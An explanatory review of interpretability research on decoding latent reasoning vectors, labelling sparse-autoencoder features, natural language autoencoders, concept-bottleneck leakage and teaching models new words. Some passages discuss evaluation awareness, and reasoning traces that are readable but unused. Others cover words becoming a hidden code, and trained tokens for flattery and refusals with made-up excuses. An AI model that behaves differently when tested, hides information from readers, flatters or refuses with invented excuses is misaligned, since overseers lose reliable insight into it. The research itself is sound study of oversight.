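Translating a model's reasoning vectors explains little if the model doesn't use them to reach its answer. To test whether it does, Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the reasoning short after zero to five of the six vectors and made the model answer. On the logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no vectors as with all six. Models that reasoned in writing needed, on average, 47% to 98% of their steps before their answers stopped changing. The vectors did matter on arithmetic, where answers stopped changing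 after 23% to 69% of them, depending on the model. Replacing the vectors with average ones lowered arithmetic accuracy by 5.8 to 31.5 percentage points.

Given the logic result, Coconut's earlier advantage over written reasoning on ProsQA seems to have come from how it was trained, not from exploring many routes at once when it answered. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer immediately, after written reasoning, or after reasoning in vectors, so all three methods had the same training. The GPT-2 version of Coconut scored 94.2% both with and without its vectors. Dilgren and Wiegreffe then decoded only the arithmetic reasoning.

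### Reading the nearest tokens

The simplest way to decode a vector is to treat it as if the model were about to write a token. An ordinary model scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product h · u of its final vector h and that token's output vector u. The tokens with the highest scores are the most likely. A latent reasoning model skips this scoring between steps, but a researcher can still compute the scores and list the top tokens. This is called vocabulary projection, or the logit lens.

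In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The worked solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the top tokens for the vectors resembled this solution without the arithmetic signs. They included 3 and 10 for the first vector, and the top token for the second was 30. The fourth included 5 and 8, the fifth gave 40, and the last gave 70.

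Dilgren and Wiegreffe checked more than a thousand problems with a program that starts from the answer and searches backward for the numbers in each step. It accepts numbers from the question or from the top ten tokens for each vector. It found a complete correct solution for 93% of the problems that this model got right, and for 65% to 71% with the other three models. When the program looked for solutions taken from other problems, even the best of five random ones matched only 2% to 8% of the time, so the lists weren't long enough to match just any solution. Longer solutions were harder to find. For the GPT-2 Coconut, the rate fell from 99% at two steps to 38% at five.

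When the models answered wrongly, the program still found a correct solution 24% to 36% of the time. That gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search can succeed only if the correct answer is among the model's top ten tokens at the position where it gives its answer. This was true for only about half of the wrong answers, so the program could not have succeeded on much more than 50% of them.

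The nearest token can also mislead. In another problem, Grayson gets two cents for a can and three for a bottle, and recycles three cans and five bottles a week for four weeks. He earns 6 cents a week from cans and 15 from bottles, which makes 21 a week and 84 in total. The program found every number except 21, and the last vector's list contained 210 and 2100. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the vector may have represented 21 even though the nearest tokens were wrong, or that the model calculated (6 + 15) × 4 in one step. Someone who took the list literally would think the model had calculated 2,100 cents, which isn't part of any sensible solution.

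Vocabulary projection has this weakness because it returns a list of tokens for every vector, even when no token expresses the vector's meaning. A vector meaning "about 92", as in the first path of Claude's addition, would presumably come out as a few numbers in the nineties, and a reader could not tell that it represented a range.

### Checking a reading without the solution

Even a correct number doesn't show which calculation produced it. In a third problem, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and the total number given out is 10 times what they have together. One of CODI's vectors read as 17, which could be 22 − 5 or, less sensibly, 5 + 22 − 10. Dilgren and Wiegreffe told these apart by changing the question and reading the vector again:

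| Change to the question | 22 − 5 predicts | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

Their second program does this without knowing the solution. It treats the top whole number for each vector as the result of an arithmetic step, lists the steps that could have produced that number, and tests each candidate with three altered questions. It then links the steps that lead to the model's answer.

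For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the program assembled a full chain for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass only one test, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. The stricter figure is better because even 5 + 22 − 10 passes one test. For the Llama version, the rates were up to 49 percentage points lower.

Wrong answers yielded a verified chain much less often than correct ones, with a gap of up to 62 percentage points for the GPT-2 Coconut. A failed translation could therefore be a sign that an answer is unreliable. Some of the gap may arise because longer problems are harder to decode and probably harder to solve. The test covered only 460 problems, chosen because their numbers were all different and each fitted in one token.

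### Steps that are readable but not used

These tests change the question, which changes everything the model computes. As Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out, they therefore show that a reading tracks a quantity, but not that the answer depends on that quantity. A stronger test keeps the question the same and changes the vectors.

*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* reports a test of this kind. Suppose Ann is 9, her brother is twice her age, and the question is how old he will be in three years. The answer is 21, but if Ann were 8 it would be 19. The researchers saved a model's vectors from the second version and inserted them while the model answered the first. An answer of 19 meant the model had used the inserted vectors.

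They did this with 824 pairs of questions. On pairs where the model could solve both versions unaided, a model given written steps followed them 99.9% of the time. CODI followed its vectors 68% of the time, and Coconut only 19%. Dilgren and Wiegreffe had found complete solutions in this same Llama version of Coconut for about two-thirds of its correct answers.

The mismatch is clearest on pairs where the change affected an intermediate result. Translating Coconut's inserted vectors showed the new values in 45% of these pairs, but its answer followed the vectors in only 9%. CODI's answer followed the vectors in 40% of pairs, but in most of those the translation didn't show the new values. So a translation can include information that doesn't affect the model's answer, or miss information that does.

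In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained a GPT-2 model on Coconut's curriculum but gave it a fixed set of learned tokens instead of feeding its vectors back. Correct intermediate results appeared in this model's readings more often overall than in CODI's. Finding such results therefore doesn't show that feeding vectors back produces the reasoning. The results may still be meaningful, because the control model can also compute at the positions of its learned tokens.

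Some latent steps clearly affect the model's answers. Removing the vectors from Aswal and colleagues' GPT-2 Coconut cut its arithmetic accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, Cywiński and colleagues found that the third and fifth vectors in the Llama version of CODI store the first two results of a three-step problem and, by replacing internal vectors, confirmed that the model needs them. The reliability of a reading evidently depends on the model and the task. Aswal and colleagues recommend treating latent steps as "hidden computation, not hidden explanation" until someone has tested their effect.

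### Learned tokens with a decoder

Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, argue that vectors are hard to train and to read because nothing fixed marks off one step from the next. Their method, Discrete Latent Reasoning, replaces the vectors with tokens from a list of 10,000 new ones. Like OneLatent, it starts from images of written solutions, about a million of them, which a document-reading network turns into vectors. Chang and colleagues then replaced each vector h with the closest entry on the list:

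token = the k that minimizes ‖h + ε − cₖ‖

Here cₖ is the vector for entry k, and ε is random noise that encourages the system to use more of the list. A decoder learned to reconstruct the written solution from the tokens. A language model then learned to write these tokens before its answer, first from examples and then by reinforcement learning.

With Qwen3-4B, the method solved 62.2% of GSM8K problems using 6.5 new tokens per problem. That beat the other latent methods in the comparison, but written reasoning solved 83.1% with about 120 tokens per problem.

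Chang and colleagues also say that the tokens remain interpretable, but they support this with only six decoded examples and don't measure how often the decoded text is right. The examples do show that the tokens contain some of the intermediate steps, because the decoder never sees the question and any correct numbers in its text must come from the tokens. For a problem about two people sharing 9 pizzas with 10 slices each, the decoder correctly produced 10 × 9 = 90 and 90 / 2 = 45.

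It then concluded that there were 45 people at the party. In other examples it changed Eliza to Ethan and meters to miles. Chang and colleagues consider these errors trivial, and for the arithmetic they are. But a choice from 10,000 tokens carries at most 13.3 bits, so six or seven tokens carry at most about 90. That is enough for several small numbers but not for a paragraph of explanation, so the decoder has to make up much of the wording, and readers can't tell from the text which parts it made up.

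In one example, the decoded reasoning does not lead to the model's answer at all. A lemon tree costs \$90 to plant and \$3 a year to look after, and bears 2,256,855 lemons a year that sell for \$1.50 each. The model correctly answered that the tree would make money in year 1, but the decoded reasoning multiplies the \$90 by \$1.50 to get \$135, and then multiplies that by 12. Chang and colleagues attribute this mismatch to noise in the reconstruction, but the model may equally have guessed from the question that so many lemons would pay for the tree right away.

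During reinforcement learning, the model was also rewarded when a second model answered correctly after seeing the question and the decoded text. This encourages useful text, but the second model can solve some problems from the question alone. Chang and colleagues don't report swapping tokens between questions, which would have tested whether the model's answer changes to match the decoded text. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026), which has the same lead author, altered the vectors of a continuous method. According to Aswal and colleagues, it found that early vectors in particular can steer the output.

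### What the models inherited

All the models whose reasoning steps researchers could read back were trained on written solutions. Coconut, like Abstract Chain-of-Thought, starts from written reasoning, CODI ties its vectors to a written version, and Discrete Latent Reasoning starts from pictures of text. If training encodes human steps in vectors, it isn't surprising that researchers can recover them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe raise this objection and warn that their method may fail on models with weaker ties to written language.

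Two controls support the objection. Aswal and colleagues' model never fed a vector back but learned from written steps, and its results were readable. The flow-matching paper includes a model that learned only to answer directly, with six pauses in place of reasoning. Its readings showed all the intermediate results in order for 3.8% of problems, compared with 38.5% for CODI. The two controls used different base models and scoring, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that readable steps come from training on written ones.

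Inherited readability could still be useful, since a developer can choose to train a model this way, but it may not last through further training. The flow-matching paper's method, FLaRe, compresses written arithmetic into eight vectors and trains a decoder to read them back. After the first stage of training, the model's answers followed inserted vectors in 91% of the pairs it could solve. After a second stage, in which the model learned from its own successful attempts, that share fell to 76%. Accuracy rose from 55.3% to 59.1%, and the share of problems in which the decoder recovered all the expected results rose slightly, from 46.0% to 48.6%. A developer who tracked only readability would have seen a small improvement and missed that the answers had come to depend less on the steps being read.

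*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) comes closest to a test without inherited reasoning steps. It studies two looped models, Ouro (2.6 billion parameters) and Huginn (3.5 billion). Neither learned to loop by compressing worked solutions, although ordinary training text contains many of them.

Wang and Reid used the Jacobian lens, a method that *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced for ordinary models. Vocabulary projection compares a vector with the output tokens as it stands. The Jacobian lens first estimates how a small change in that vector would, on average, change a later one:

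J = average of ∂h_later / ∂h_now

The lens uses J to carry the vector forward, then reads off the nearest tokens. When Ouro was given a sentence about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the lens could find "Italy" inside the model, although the word wasn't in the prompt.

The lens worked only over short distances. When Wang and Reid aimed it at Ouro's final output, the first three of the model's four loops seemed to contain only punctuation. When they aimed it at the end of each loop instead, it found meaningful content from the second loop on. In Huginn, it worked across only about two of 16 passes. An empty reading may therefore mean that the lens has failed, and the model may still be thinking in concepts people could name.

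Finding "Italy" is also much easier than recovering an argument. Wang and Reid cite an earlier study of Huginn that found little evidence of a readable chain of thought. In that study, two ways of reading the same vectors disagreed systematically. In models that weren't taught to compress written steps, researchers have so far read individual concepts but not a verified line of reasoning.

None of these studies decodes latent reasoning at frontier scale. Their largest latent reasoning model is a version of Discrete Latent Reasoning with eight billion parameters. Its paper includes examples of decoded text but doesn't test whether the model's answers depend on that text.

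## What is lost when a model's concepts are described in existing words?

The latent reasoning that researchers have decoded so far consists mostly of numbers, which all have names, but much else that a model represents may not. Hewitt and colleagues argue that existing words are not enough for understanding AI and that people will have to coin new ones.

Hewitt and colleagues start from the premise that machines and people divide up the world differently. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo surprised top Go players with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. They suspect that the program had recognized a pattern that people still have no concept for. A description also needs a useful level of detail. A full list of a network's weights is exact but unreadable, while "AlphaZero will give up pieces for a better position" is readable but too vague to predict the next move. The words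 that survive in a language fall between these extremes. Nobody needs a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, and "thing" covers so much that a listener learns almost nothing from it.

Hewitt and colleagues also worry about confirmation bias. Researchers enjoy finding humanlike ideas in a network, and a name like "sentiment neuron" encourages them to stop looking once they have found one. Hewitt and colleagues would add a subscript M, for "machine", to the word "sentiment".

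Hewitt and colleagues also present the opposing argument, that people don't coin a word every time they learn something because a longer description in familiar words is usually enough. They agree that some description may exist for any concept, though it might be long and cumbersome. But they ask readers to imagine having no word for "house" and having to describe one every time. Conversation would be slower, and nobody could combine the description with other words to form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

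With this reply they give up the literal claim in their title, as the theory of definitions requires. Their remaining argument is about length, and its strength depends on the concept. If a paragraph of English describes a concept well, a new word for it is a convenience. If the shortest accurate description is a million numbers long, it hardly matters whether we call the concept inexpressible or just very long to express. A new word for such a concept helps only if people can learn its meaning from examples. Four grandmasters learned new chess ideas from AlphaZero in roughly this way, by studying positions and the program's moves.

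The point about confirmation bias doesn't depend on the description's length, because a short word like "sentiment" may be wrong. A longer description, such as "sentiment, but only in reviews", could correct it. Readers would learn from a new name that the model's concept differs from sentiment, but not how it differs.

How much a readable description leaves out is an empirical question, and most of the evidence comes from short labels that language models write for parts of other models.

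### How a feature gets its label

To get parts small enough to label, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to take a model's vectors apart. It relies on the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than its vectors have numbers, by giving each concept a direction and using only a few directions at once. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write this as

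x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where x is the model's vector, the d's are learned directions and the z's are their strengths, nearly all of them zero. Standard training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

where x̂ is the vector rebuilt from the parts. The first term penalizes an inaccurate copy and the second penalizes using many directions. For Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model whose vectors have 2,304 numbers, Korznikov and colleagues learned 73,728 directions and kept between 80 and 320 of them active at a time. Each direction is called a feature, like the units that Lindsey and colleagues used to trace addition.

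This training doesn't reward features for being understandable to people, so the features have to be named afterward. A language model reads excerpts in which a feature is strongly active and writes a short phrase describing what the excerpts have in common. If the feature is active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", the phrase might be "mathematics".

A second language model then has to predict the feature's activity in new text from the label alone. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, describes the usual tests. In simulation, the scorer estimates how active the feature is at every token, and the label's score is the correlation with the true values. In detection, the scorer reads an excerpt and answers whether the feature is active in it. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the scorer answers whether those tokens fit the label. The score for yes-or-no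 answers is the balanced accuracy:

½ × (share of active excerpts answered "yes" + share of inactive excerpts answered "no")

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect answers give 1.

The choice of excerpts matters a great deal, so *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses one set of articles for writing labels and another for testing them. It also has two language models test each other's labels. The labeler sees excerpts where the feature is weakly active as well as those where it is most active, which makes an overly narrow label less likely. The test deliberately includes some difficult excerpts, in which the feature is inactive but a similar one is active.

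### A label that passes the test

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature in Gemma-2-9B that was active on words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford" but seemed to skip "state", which had a feature of its own. Labelers need the difficult excerpts to notice this exception, because one who saw only the active words would reasonably write "words beginning with 'sta'".

Suppose this label goes through a detection test with 50 active and 50 inactive excerpts. Every active excerpt contains a word beginning with "sta", so the scorer answers "yes" each time and is right. If the inactive excerpts are random and only one of them happens to contain "state", the scorer is right about the other 49. The label scores

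½ × (50/50 + 49/50) = 0.99.

Now suppose the inactive excerpts are ones in which the neighboring feature is active. All 50 contain "state", the scorer wrongly answers "yes" to every one, and the score falls to

½ × (50/50 + 0/50) = 0.5.

English can easily express the correction as "words beginning with 'sta', except 'state'". The feature itself is odd. Kim and colleagues classify the pair of features as a fault of the sparse autoencoder, which split one pattern in two at an arbitrary point. A new word for the larger part would only name an accident of training.

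### How often labels fail

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for this kind of gap. They gave a language model 15 excerpts that activate a feature, without its label, and had it write ten similar ones. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. People compared the original excerpts with 62 new texts that had not activated the feature and rated 79% of the new texts indistinguishable, almost the same as the 83% for real excerpts.

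About 6% of features that looked well labeled failed to activate on much of what their labels describe. The true share could be quite different, because only 2,061 of the 10,000 features Tian and colleagues started with were common and simple enough to test. Even a rare gap of this kind could matter if a safety team relied on a feature labeled "harmful requests", because the team would get no warning when the feature failed to activate on one.

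Labels can also be accurate but too coarse. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that experts had labeled by hand. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features.

McCann measured the loss in bits. Identifying one feature among 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits. If n features share a label, a reader who knows the label still needs log₂ n bits to identify the right one. This remaining uncertainty averaged 2.85 bits across all the features, equivalent to choosing among about seven. A researcher usually knows which layer a feature came from, which narrows the choice. But the 101 features labeled "plural nouns" came from 18 places in two models, so on average five or six in each place would still share the label.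 Thirteen of the collection's fifteen most common labels concern singular and plural, and a more varied collection would probably have fewer duplicates.

Some of the experts had added notes to their labels, recording that different "plural nouns" features were active mainly in algebra, in scientific writing or in several languages. Existing words could express these distinctions, but three-word labels had no room for them. Much of what the labels in this collection lost was due to their brevity.

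Kim and colleagues asked more broadly how many features have a good label at all. Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours sorting 16,384 features from Gemma-2-9B. They classified 45% to 51% of the features as "well-explained" and 43% to 46% as "noisy activation", meaning that the features' excerpts had no visible pattern.

These percentages are rough. Each researcher assigned final categories to only about 100 features by hand, and a classifier extended those judgments to the rest. The team compared both kinds of judgment with a more careful set that one author made with help from a language model. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement with that set was 0.60 to 0.65 for the hand-made judgments but only 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifier's. The comparison put the classifier at a disadvantage because it used features that the system had selected partly for being ambiguous.

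The "noisy" features are the most likely place to find concepts without words, because a feature that tracks a distinction nobody has drawn would look like noise to a person reading excerpts. A feature that tracks nothing in particular would look the same, and reading more excerpts can't tell the two apart. Researchers could instead change the feature's strength and see whether the model's behavior changes consistently across many prompts. Until someone does that on a large scale, the share of "noisy" features can't be used to put a useful limit on how many concepts lack a word.

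### What a good score shows

A high score is weak evidence that a label names something the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues built sparse autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values, or with directions kept close to random ones. Labels for these autoencoders' features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for those of fully trained autoencoders. Almost any direction will be active on some excerpts, and a language model can often find a phrase that fits them.

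Another test used artificial vectors made from 3,200 known directions. Four kinds of sparse autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the vectors, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions. If that also happens in real models, many labels describe artifacts of the sparse autoencoder.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that label scores were surprisingly similar for trained language models and for models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In *SAEBench* (2025), label scores were also only slightly higher for a trained model than for a random one, but most of the other tests clearly separated the two. The weakness therefore seems to lie more in the label scores than in what sparse autoencoders find.

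Chen found that the test has a more basic problem because its format can reveal the answers. On Neuronpedia, a public website of labeled features, active excerpts in the fuzzing test have marks on their strongly active tokens. Inactive excerpts have no such tokens, so the software gives each a fixed number of marks, usually more than an active excerpt has. For features from GPT-2, active excerpts averaged 1.9 marks and inactive ones 3.6. A rule that is given the fixed number and answers "no" whenever an excerpt has that many marks scored 0.969 without using any labels. Language models that read the labels scored 0.838. A rule that used only the marks, without being given the fixed number, still scored 0.902 on new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

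Chen doesn't show that the language models use this cue, or that it changes which features rank highest. The labels do contain information. On ordinary text without such cues, one scorer's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activity when given the right label and 0.013 when given another feature's label. But even the higher correlation leaves most of a feature's behavior unexplained.

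*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a 2026 survey, recommends treating every label as a hypothesis. Someone who labels a feature "sentiment" might mean that it predicts a text's sentiment, that turning it up makes the model's writing more positive, or that the model relies on it when judging sentiment. Each claim needs a different test, and the usual score tests only the first. A reader can't tell from the word "sentiment" which claim the researcher has tested. This supports Hewitt and colleagues' complaint about familiar names, although a new word would be equally ambiguous.

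Newer labeling systems are designed to produce more specific labels. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports labels that distinguish unrelated features better than Neuronpedia's, which tend to be broad. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) generates labels directly from a feature's vector. Its feature-quality filter removes vague labels such as "things" and "important words", along with features that seem to mix unrelated meanings. This filtering makes sense for building a good labeler, but it also removes features that follow a single distinction no one has named. Good results on the remaining features therefore mainly show that the system can label concepts people already have words for.

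### Describing a vector in prose

Some systems describe a whole vector at once instead of its individual features. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to take another model's vectors in place of some input tokens and answer questions about them. A user can ask almost anything, but may get a confident wrong answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that the confidence such a model states doesn't reflect the uncertainty researchers can detect in its own vectors.

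Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, which turns a vector into text and then rebuilds the vector from the text, has no question to answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, score it by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt vectors) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean vector)

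A perfect copy scores 1, and a system that ignores the text scores 0. The two halves first learned from Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each vector, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8 on three Claude models.

Some or all of the missing 20% to 40% may still be expressible in English, because the descriptions were under 500 tokens long and the scores were still rising slowly with training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it possible that some information in a model is "unverbalizable", and their experiments don't settle the question. One could give the writer more room, or let it use a few hundred new tokens as well as English, and see which raises the score more.

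Their early experiments show that rebuilding vectors doesn't require English. When they left out the summaries at the start, some runs began producing garbled text while the score went up. In the finished systems, the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning, because rephrasing a description or translating it into French lowered the score only a little.

Many of the descriptions' details are false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that does not appear in the passage. Themes were right more often than details. As the score improved, the rate of false statements stayed about the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and check them by other means.

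Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem is more basic than invented details. The training rewards text that identifies a vector, and text can do that without describing what the vector does in the model, just as a postal code identifies a street without describing it. They also object to Anthropic's description of the system as "turning Claude's thoughts into text", because readers may take the output as testimony.

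Šekrst and Geld's best example is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The descriptions mentioned tests more often when Claude was being tested, and less often when researchers rewrote the prompts to be more realistic. They accept that something in the model tracks this difference. But a vector that responded only to artificial wording or a benchmark's format would give the same results, so the evidence doesn't establish that the model believes anything.

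Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that the descriptions do more than identify the vectors. In one experiment, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Claude usually gave an even number. The researchers took a description of one of Claude's vectors, changed "reward" to "penalty" and turned both versions back into vectors. Adding the difference between them to Claude's own vector made Claude give odd numbers much more often, so the change of word evidently had roughly the right effect. Šekrst and Geld reply that this shows a causal connection, but not whether "belief" is the right name for what changed. Like "sentiment", the word "belief" implies more than anyone has tested here.

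An imprecise description can still show researchers which data to check directly. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, descriptions in ordinary words suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

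### Making the model use named concepts

These methods describe a model after it has learned. A concept bottleneck model has to use named concepts from the start. It works in two stages:

ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

The first stage, g, turns an input x into a list ĉ of concept scores, and the second, f, computes the answer ŷ from them. A person can read the scores, correct one that is wrong and see how the answer changes.

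Pang Wei Koh and colleagues tested the idea in 2020 on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing color and beak shape. A standard network got 17.5% of the species wrong. A concept bottleneck model got 19.9% wrong when its two stages were trained together, and 24.0% when they were trained separately. The concept models did about as well as the standard network at grading arthritis from knee X-rays. The accuracy lost by using only named concepts therefore depends on how well the list suits the task.

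Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give the objective for training both stages together as

λ × (error on the concepts) + (error on the answer).

A small λ does little to keep each score tied to the concept it is named after. The scores can then carry information about other things, a problem called leakage. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumor's grade, which is how aggressive it looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the listed concepts covers.

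Suppose, for illustration, that grade is the only concept, that the right treatment depends only on whether the cancer has spread, and that the biopsy image contains some faint sign of it. Four kinds of patient are equally common:

| Grade | Has the cancer spread? | Correct concept value | Model's score for "high grade" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | 0 | 0.1 |
| Low | Yes | 0 | 0.2 |
| High | No | 1 | 0.8 |
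| High | Yes | 1 | 0.9 |

If we round the scores to 0 or 1, the model gets every patient's grade right, so checking the concepts reveals no errors. But the second stage can learn that 0.2 and 0.9 mean the cancer has spread, and choose the right treatment every time. Someone who knew only the true grades would choose the right treatment half the time. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy above what the true concepts allow, which here is 100% − 50% = 50 percentage points.

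Correcting a score then becomes dangerous. Suppose the model gives 0.1 to a patient whose tumor is high grade but hasn't spread. A doctor notices the mistake and changes the score to 1. The second stage treats a score that high as a sign of spread and recommends the wrong treatment, even though the correction was right.

Something similar happens in trained models. Parisini and colleagues trained small models on an artificial task with two concepts, where the answer was "yes" if either concept was present. With λ at 0.01, the scores for the first concept came to resemble the answer more than the concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model classifies people as male or female and uses its score for "young" to encode the name of a basketball team. It adds that leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make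 the model perform worse.

Parisini and colleagues identify an incomplete list of concepts as one of the main causes of leakage. When a model's vocabulary is too small, its words can therefore take on a second, private meaning, much as "red" did for Baronchelli's agents. The restriction then misleads readers, who believe they know what "high grade" means.

### Attempts to stop leakage

The surest way to prevent leakage is to train the two stages separately and round every score to 0 or 1 before the second stage uses it. Parisini and colleagues note that such a model can't leak by their definition. In the example above, rounding would also reduce the accuracy to 50%, and the only way to recover the lost accuracy without leakage would be to add "has spread" to the list.

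A less restrictive design, the concept embedding model, represents each concept with a vector instead of a single score and often matches the accuracy of an unrestricted network. But a vector can also hold more hidden information, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that these models may be even less interpretable than the original concept bottleneck models.

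*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared leakage in four designs, measured as how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than its true value does. Two newer designs leaked more than the original, which scored 0.052. Concept embedding models scored 0.098, and a design that represents uncertainty about each concept scored 0.108. An energy-based design, which rates how well concepts and answers fit together, scored only 0.002 because it predicted the answer from the image and bypassed its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore no help unless the model also uses its concepts. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little.

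*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) drops the fixed list. A language model that can read images writes a caption for each picture, and a classifier sees only the caption. The paper reports competitive accuracy and says that the design can't leak. Visual details can reach the classifier only through the text, and a caption can mention whatever matters. But if someone also trained the captioning model to help the classifier, its word choices could become a code, and a reader would have the same trouble as with the biopsy scores.

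Language models are harder to restrict in this way because no short list of concepts determines the next word of a sentence. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025), Chung-En Sun and colleagues built restricted models that classify texts almost as accurately as ordinary ones. For writing text, they placed a layer of named concepts, such as "sports" and "business", beside an unnamed layer, which they trained not to contain information about the named concepts. Raising the value of "sports" makes the model write about sports, but most of the information it needs for grammar, facts and style still passes through the unnamed layer.

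Huang and colleagues built a bottleneck into a system that answers questions about another model's vectors. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, every answer has to pass through a few active concepts. The system learns those concepts instead of taking them from a list of names, so people still have to work out what each one means. They use the same labeling methods and run the same risk of choosing a label that fits only the examples they looked at.

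## Can a new word carry a concept between a model and a person?

Researchers who can't find a good label for something in a model can instead try teaching the model a word of their own. Hewitt and colleagues suggested this in their position paper calling for new vocabulary, and Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*.

### Training one vector

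Neologism learning adds one new token to a trained language model's vocabulary. The token's embedding starts as a copy of an ordinary word's embedding. Training then adjusts that embedding and no other parameters in the model.

Hewitt and colleagues used Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model. To teach it a word for flattery, they took questions like "How do I get promoted?" and added "Give me a ~flattery answer", where "~flattery" is just the researchers' label for the new token. Each question came with two answers. A stronger model wrote the preferred answer after being told to flatter the user as much as possible. The rejected one was the kind of answer Gemma normally gives.

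Training minimizes a loss with two parts:

−ln σ(β(c − r)) − ln σ(βc)

Here c is how much the log-probability of the preferred answer has risen since training began, and r is the same for the rejected answer. β is a fixed scale, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start c and r are both zero, so the loss is 1.39. With β at 0.2, raising c to 10 lowers the loss to 0.25, but lowering r to −10 instead lowers it only to 0.82. Without the second part of the loss, the vector could score well just by making Gemma avoid its usual answers.

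The researchers trained seven words this way. Four were for long, short, single-sentence and flattering answers, and the others were for wrong answers, refusals with a made-up excuse, and answers that use "like" as often as possible. Each word had 2,100 training instances, from 700 questions used three times each, and the test used 100 other questions. The score for a word is the share of the gap it closes:

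(result with the new word − usual result) / (result for the preferred answers − usual result)

For example, a language model rated Gemma's usual answers 1.6 out of 10 for flattery and the preferred answers 8.5. With the new word, Gemma's answers scored 8.7, so the word closed 103% of the gap. The seven words closed 92% of the gap on average. The word for long answers closed the least, at 36%. It raised the average length from 778 words to 1,046, while the preferred answers averaged 1,512.

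### Asking the model what the word means

Gemma could describe some of its new words, even though no training example described them. For example, it generated the description that answers of the "wrong" kind show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". Hewitt and colleagues call this ability self-verbalization.

A model can also make up such descriptions, so the researchers checked them with plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word with the description and measured whether Gemma's answers changed in the same way. For example, when Gemma offered "unrivaled" as a synonym for the flattery word, they asked it for an "unrivaled answer" and rated the flattery. The synonym closed 25% of the gap.

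Gemma's first synonym for each word closed 25% of the gap on average. Even this average depends heavily on "statement", which closed 86% of the gap for single-sentence answers. The other six synonyms averaged 15%.

Training changed what the new words' vectors made Gemma do, but some of the synonyms it gave when asked apparently still reflected what the vectors had meant before training. The word for using "like" a lot began as a copy of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". The word for short answers began as a copy of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself.

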